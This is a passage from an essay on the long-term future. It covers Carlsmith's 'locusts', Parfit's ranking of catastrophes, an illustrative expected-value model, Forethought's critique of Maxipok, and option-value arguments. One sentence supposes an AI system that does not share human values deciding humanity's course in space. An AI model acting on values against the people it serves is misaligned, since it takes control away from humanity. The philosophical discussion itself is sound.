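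A world of locusts might also contain some good things. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Constant competition might produce as much variety as an ecosystem. Carlsmith is less hopeful about joy and beauty, and he points out that cooperation among the strong does not imply kindness to the weak. He concludes that such a world might be acceptable, but that the chance it would be terrible is too high to let it happen.

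How much locusts could take depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier, and so estimates that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare, which nobody has seen. The commenter also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, strong defences around each star would not protect anyone, and somebody would have to police every settlement.

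### Control and competition

If attack is easier than defence, people who want to keep locusts out have to stop anyone from creating them, or stop them before they grow. Carlsmith mentions limits on space settlement, reproduction, military power and even technical progress. He finds these measures frightening, and compares them to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce them could become a tyranny, or an incompetent monopoly under which nobody experiments or learns. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition.

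Such an authority would have many of the tools that a permanent regime needs. It would watch for dangerous rivals, control who could leave for other stars, and have no outside competitor to expose its failures. A peaceful balance of power has a similar drawback. If star systems are easy to defend, the defenses that stop locusts from seizing them also stop anyone from taking one from the heirs of a cruel or foolish founder.

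Whether a world authority would be better than unrestrained competition depends partly on how much value a permanent mistake would destroy. Suppose that competition would destroy 20 per cent of the future's value on average, and that an authority would prevent this but might make some mistake permanent. If the mistake would destroy 90 per cent of the value, as it easily could on a fussy view, the authority does more harm than good once the chance of the mistake exceeds about 22 per cent. If the mistake would destroy only 20 per cent, like the loss of music, the authority is no worse than competition even if the mistake is certain.

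Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently forbid locusts and weapons that could end civilisation, but leave every other law open to revision. Condition 4 would then hold for most mistakes, including a ban on music.

It would be difficult to keep the list of permanent rules short. MacAskill warns that a world that begins by committing itself only to minimal moral norms could go on to fix much more. Each generation would have its own idea of what was too dangerous to leave open, and would have the means to settle it permanently. People in the silent civilisation who thought music was a vice might consider a ban on it an obvious addition to the list.

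## How bad are different catastrophes if the claim holds only in part?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He expects most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

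His reason is how much time may be left. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If a billion years were a day, civilisation would have lasted less than a second so far. The first war kills nearly everyone alive, but only the second also ends humanity's chance to live through the time that remains.

Parfit expects two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community). They would regret the lost achievements, since the greatest ones probably lie in future centuries.

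The ranking depends on what the surviving 1 per cent go on to do. Let r be the share of the future's expected value that remains after the first war, ignoring the immediate deaths. The first war then destroys 1 − r of that value, and killing the survivors as well destroys the remaining r. The second loss is larger only if r is more than a half. It is 99 times as large if r is 0.99, but only 1.5 times as large if r is 0.6. If the survivors' descendants live in fishing villages until the end, r is close to zero and the two wars are almost equally bad. Rodriguez's estimates of recovery would put r near 1, but only if the new civilisation is about as good as the old one, which Beckstead doubts.

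In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people, and one that killed everyone. Among the 213 people who ranked these outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent thought the second difference, between the two catastrophes, was greater than the first. The figure was 50 per cent in a group who read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, and 77 per cent in a group who read that the survivors' descendants would live in a world better than ours in every conceivable way. So many people accept Parfit's ranking once somebody assures them that recovery will happen and turn out well, but these are the points in dispute. Sympathy for the victims also matters. When the victims were zebras, 44 per cent thought the second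 difference was greater, without any assurance about the future.

### What almost every good needs

In *Existential risk as common cause*, Gavin Leech (2018) imagines someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She could spend her time in galleries or earn money to support artists, but she also has a reason to help prevent the extinction of life, which would destroy all art and stop any more from being made. The same reasoning works for friendship, knowledge, adventure and nearly anything else people might value for its own sake.

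This makes preventing extinction worthwhile, but not necessarily the most important thing. It would be the most important only if extinction were fairly likely fairly soon and people could reduce the risk. If both are true, Leech finds it implausible that one lifetime spent promoting art could outweigh all the art of the future, at least for consequentialists who give reasonable weight to future lives.

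He lists the people who can ignore the argument. Some are almost certain that nothing can change the risk. Egoists care only about themselves, and "parochialists" think that duties to those close to them outweigh duties to any number of strangers. Nihilists think that nothing is good or bad. Others reject using probabilities in moral decisions, or think that more of a good thing stops mattering once there is enough.

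Another exception comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value and promoting it. Someone honours honesty by telling the truth, and promotes it by making honesty more common. Kantians and Aristotelians mostly honour values, so they need to prevent extinction only if doing so is itself a duty or part of a virtue such as generosity.

The last group think that human life does more harm than good. A deep ecologist might welcome an event that killed every human and spared everything else, though Leech points out that it would have to be very precise. One commenter replies that the brightening sun will kill most animals and plants within about a billion years unless people shade the planet.

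Another commenter points out that the argument also works in reverse. Suffering, cruelty and injustice require survivors too, and people agree more about these evils than about any particular good. To answer this, a defender has to expect the good in the future to outweigh the bad. That may well be right, but showing it requires evidence about what survivors would do, which the list of goods doesn't provide.

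Survival is also not enough to preserve value, since the silent civilisation has billions of survivors but no music. People in the ruined civilisation have lost their power but still sing, so Leech's argument supports a fear of extinction much more directly than a fear of losing power.

### An illustrative model

To compare different catastrophes, we can give each condition of the repair argument a probability. Let *p* be the chance that power lasts or returns, *a* the chance that the people who hold it then aim at the good, and *f* the chance that they are free to change course. These are conditions 2, 3 and 4, and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If only futures that meet all three have any value, and each of those is worth 1, the expected value of the future is

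V = p × a × f.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that without a new catastrophe the three chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, so that V is 0.36. A collapse of civilisation makes power less likely to return and its later holders somewhat less likely to aim at the good. A bad entrenchment, such as a cruel constitution enforced by machines, doesn't affect power or aims but makes it much harder to change course.

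| Event | *p* | *a* | *f* | Expected value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new catastrophe | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | – |
| Collapse | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 38% |
| Bad entrenchment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 75% |
| Extinction | 0 | – | – | 0 | 100% |

On these figures, entrenchment is about twice as bad as collapse, although it kills nobody and people keep all their power. Parfit's ranking also holds, but only by a modest margin. Collapse destroys 38 per cent of the future's value and extinction destroys the remaining 62 per cent as well, so going from collapse to extinction loses about 1.6 times as much value as collapse itself.

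The first version of the model is harsh, because it treats a comfortable but misguided civilisation as no better than an empty planet. In a second version, futures in which people keep their power but fail one of the other conditions are worth 0.3. The formula becomes

V = p × [af + 0.3 × (1 − af)].

| Event | Expected value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| No new catastrophe | 0.52 | – |
| Collapse | 0.37 | 30% |
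| Bad entrenchment | 0.33 | 36% |
| Extinction | 0 | 100% |

Entrenchment now loses less than half as much value as before, because people stuck with a mistake still have something worth having. If failed futures are worth more than about 0.4, collapse is worse than entrenchment. Someone with an easygoing view, on which many futures are mostly great, should therefore fear collapse more, and someone with a fussy view should usually fear entrenchment more.

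The choice of version also affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. In the first version, entrenchment passes Greaves's lower threshold of 50 per cent but not her preferred threshold of 90 per cent. In the second, it passes neither. Collapse doesn't pass either threshold in either version.

A value-specific mistake is usually much less serious. In the first version, people in every future with any value can correct the mistake and want to, so the only losses are the effort of restoring music and the years without it. If nobody can ever remake or replace music, all of its value is lost, which was 20 points out of 100 in the earlier example. In the second version, even restorable music may stay lost in the futures where people do not want it or cannot bring it back. If those futures would otherwise have had music, and it would have made up a fifth of their value, the expected loss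 is about 6 per cent. The loss could be far greater if value is a product of several factors.

We can also use the model to rank improvements. In the first version, adding 0.1 to *p*, *f* or *a* raises the expected value by 11, about 12 or 20 per cent respectively. Raising *a* helps most because it is the lowest of the three chances. In the second version, the gains are about 11, 6 and 10 per cent, so protecting power comes first by a small margin. These comparisons do not show which improvement is easiest or how likely each catastrophe is. If a bad entrenchment is twice as likely as extinction, for example, its expected damage is 1.5 times that of extinction in the first version and about 0.7 times in the second.

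### The rule of minimising existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule "Maxipok". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that following it can make the future worse.

In its main example, new biological weapons give small terrorist groups a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript *b* marks what happens if people waste their effort, and *x* marks what happens if they take some action. The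 action then changes the expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Forethought calls the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. For the world government, the first is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Under Maxipok, only the first term counts, which favours the government. Counting both terms, the government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent.

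Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with few in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, people cannot make a good future 5 per cent worse, and can only change the chance of getting one.

The first version of the illustrative model satisfies Dichotomy because every future is worth either 1 or 0, so maximising the chance of a future worth 1 also maximises expected value. In the second version, Maxipok has to class the futures worth 0.3 as either OK or catastrophic. If they count as OK, the rule favours an authority that raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowers *f* from 0.8 to 0.6, although the expected value falls from 0.52 to 0.48. If they count as catastrophes, the rule treats them as no better than extinction, and favours a slightly better chance of complete success even at a much higher risk of extinction.

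### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Bostrom suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation may gradually approach the best one, as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. Forethought and *Convergence and Compromise* give much the same reply, that people with power may learn what is good but not care.

Another defence of Dichotomy is that value may have a low upper limit, so that most futures without extinction come close to it. Forethought replies that bad futures seem to have no such limit. In one thought experiment, the whole solar system will become a hell full of beings in agony, and a new technology will either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger. If having ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. So even if good futures are all about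 equally good, bad ones can differ enormously in how bad they are, and making them less bad may be among the best things people can do.

The most interesting defence is that the best use of resources may be far better than any other likely use. Forethought uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If ordinary good things produce less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources, a future in which nobody pursues valorium is close to worthless by comparison.

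Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but the relevant comparison is with what people are likely to make. Some reports of extreme experiences suggest that experiences can differ hugely in value. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life, which would make each of those seconds tens of millions of times as good as an ordinary one. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount, and pleasure may work similarly.

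People's choices suggest a smaller range. Suppose someone can choose between ten years as good as the best moments of her life and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Forethought thinks the guaranteed option is intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests we don't see the best possible experience as more than a thousand times better than the best we have known. But Forethought remains agnostic, because human brains evolved for reproduction rather than joy, and we may be bad at imagining what other minds could feel.

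### Divided resources and uncertain values

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. Those who want valorium could have 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the resources, and the value of the future would vary with their share. Individuals may also divide what they own between doing good and pleasing themselves.

Suppose that *a* in the illustrative model is the share of power held by people who aim at the good, still 50 per cent, rather than the chance that everyone in power does. The expected value is still 0.36, but it now comes from a 72 per cent chance of a future worth 0.5 instead of a 36 per cent chance of a future worth 1. If the good group's share rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected value rises by 0.0072, the same gain as from raising the chance of keeping power by 1.8 percentage points. The change in shares is too small to count as preventing a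 catastrophe, so we would miss it if we looked only for catastrophes.

This seems to be Forethought's strongest objection, because it does not depend on how much better the best things are. But it requires the shares to persist. If one group always ends up with everything, a small change in shares matters only by changing who is likely to win, and futures may be dichotomous after all.

Forethought's other general objection is that nobody can be sure of Dichotomy. Someone might think there is a 50 per cent chance that every future is worth either 0 or 1, and a 50 per cent chance that futures are spread evenly between the two. She should then put the chance of a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9 at 40 per cent, so for her the future is not dichotomous.

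This argument is too quick, as Forethought admits. If the best futures would be vastly better on the dichotomous view than on the other, she might have to act as though the dichotomous view were true even if she thought it unlikely. None of the obvious ways of comparing moral theories has this result for views with a low upper limit on value. Some of them do for valorium, but they also lead to a familiar problem. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that valorium is a thousand times as good as other things, a 1 per cent chance to a hundred thousand times, and a 0.1 per cent chance to ten billion times. Multiplying each chance by the corresponding factor gives 100, 1,000 and 10 million, so the least likely view dominates, and she could always add a stranger view that would dominate that one.

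A defender of Maxipok can also raise the wash-out objection that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Forethought answers that some kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. If everything except extinction did wash out, people should simply maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. They would then have little reason to work on AI alignment, since AI systems that replaced humanity would also be a civilisation originating with humans.

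Forethought recommends a broader category of "grand challenges", events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. On the illustrative figures, collapse, entrenchment, extinction and the permanent loss of music would all qualify. Felling an ancient forest that would have lasted another 10,000 years would not, because in the earlier example it reduced the future's value by only one ten-millionth.

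### Keeping the choice open

People who doubt that the future will be good may still want humanity to survive so that later generations can decide. Our descendants can stay on Earth if they learn that spreading through space would be a disaster, but nobody can reverse extinction. This resembles the case of the wild valley, whose owners gained from waiting because they could later act on what they had learned.

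Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Survival is then worth 0 on average. If people could always recognise a bad future and stop it in time, survival would be worth 0.5 on average, because a bad future would be worth 0 instead of −1.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people are least able or willing to stop in the worst futures. A future whose inhabitants could reflect carefully and act together for everybody's good would probably not be so bad. If only one bad future in ten has such inhabitants, survival is worth 0.5 − 0.45, or 0.05. That is a tenth of what the choice to stop would be worth if people could always use it.

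Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask when later generations would make a better decision than we could about whether to settle space. They would need better values, a better understanding of what settling space would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral grounds. To stay at home, they would also have to resist strong economic incentives and stop any group from leaving without permission. People who could do all this would probably also treat others well if they did settle space, so the choice matters least for them. An indifferent or malicious ruler, or an AI system that does not share human values, would make a worse decision than we would. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the option to stay at home is worth only 0.07, while the value of the future very probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

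Lukas Gloor makes a similar objection on behalf of people who want above all to prevent suffering. If philosophically careful altruists control the future, he argues, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before anyone compassionate has control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that people might begin to settle space before they have reflected together, and that the distances between their civilisations would then make it hard to coordinate.

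These objections assume that reflective people would choose well. One commenter on the post doubts this, because many people accept terrible suffering for some great good, or approve of harsh punishment. Keeping a choice open is most useful to the person who will make it, and humanity may choose what a particular altruist would hate.

Some option value remains. Gloor points out that there may still be suffering to prevent after a long period of reflection, and that our descendants may discover facts that change the question. He also thinks that if people eventually come to value what the future contains, the future may contain more of it. He considers option value highly relevant for anyone who thinks hopeful moral views have a reasonably large chance of being right, but not enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who thinks that chance is small.

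The objection also applies only to surviving now in order to choose later, not to measures that make a particular decision easier to reverse. Forethought suggests, for example, that major treaties on digital minds expire unless governments renew them, and that governments temporarily ban claims to resources in space. In the model, such measures would raise *f* directly, without assuming that survivors will be free to change course.

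### When power does more harm than good

In 2011, Parfit wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will". A pessimist can agree that people could create a wonderful future and still predict that they won't.

Most people do not share this pessimism. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports surveys in which about two-thirds of American participants and 70 per cent of Chinese participants said human extinction within a century would be bad. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither.

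The case for pessimism is clearest if failed futures are worse than nothing. Suppose they are worth −1 in the model, and successful ones are still worth 1. Without a new catastrophe, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.18. Making power completely secure would lower it to −0.2, because power is more likely to lead to a bad future than a good one. Survival has a positive expected value in this model only if failed futures are worth more than about −0.67.

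People with power can do great harm without wanting to, as factory farming shows. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it very unlikely that future people will value exactly what we would hate on reflection. But people who care about other things could create vast numbers of sentient workers or simulated minds and ignore their pain.

On views that give priority to preventing suffering, even a mostly happy future can be bad. Suppose each inhabited planet contains a hundred units of happiness and one unit of suffering. Someone who weighs both equally will value each planet at 99 and want more of them, while someone who weighs suffering a thousand times as heavily will value each at −900 and see every new settlement as another disaster. For her, the repair argument has the wrong starting point, because she would rather people had less power, even if they would use great power fairly well.

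Brauner and Grosse-Holz give such people several reasons to prevent extinction anyway. If humans die out, another species or an alien civilisation may settle the same region of space and behave worse. Suppose the probability that others settle it is *q*, and they would cause *x* times as much harm as humans. Human extinction then reduces the expected harm only if *q* × *x* is less than 1. If *q* is 0.5, human survival is better only if the others would be more than twice as bad, and nobody knows whether they would be. Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, and many efforts to prevent extinction also prevent smaller disasters or help countries cooperate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most consequentialist views and roughly neutral on some.

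The value of survival may also depend on which danger people escape. Philip Trammell, in *Which World Gets Saved*, contrasts a world whose people will eventually become peaceful with one whose people will always be prone to violence. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that our world is the peaceful kind, with a future worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance that it is the violent kind, with a future worth −1. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either, so deflecting one saves a future worth 0.4 on average. But suppose the chance of a war that would kill everybody is 1 per cent in the peaceful world and 10 per cent in the violent one. If our world needs saving from such a war, there is only about a 19 per cent chance that it is the peaceful kind, and the future saved is worth about −0.6 on average.

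Commenters on Trammell's post reply that wars can start by accident, and that one leader's decision to start a war is weak evidence of what people will be like centuries later. If the war were only twice as likely in the violent world, the saved future would be worth about 0.08. The consideration can therefore reduce the value of preventing a war without making it negative.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives. It does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. In the pessimistic version of the model, raising the chance that powerful people aim at the good from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the expected value from −0.18 to about −0.04, and the same change also improves the expected value in the hopeful versions. Hopeful and pessimistic people can therefore work together to improve the motives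 of those who will hold power, even if they disagree about whether more power would be good. Their agreement is limited, because someone who thinks that no happiness can outweigh torture will want those in power to care about preventing torture, and may not care what else they achieve.
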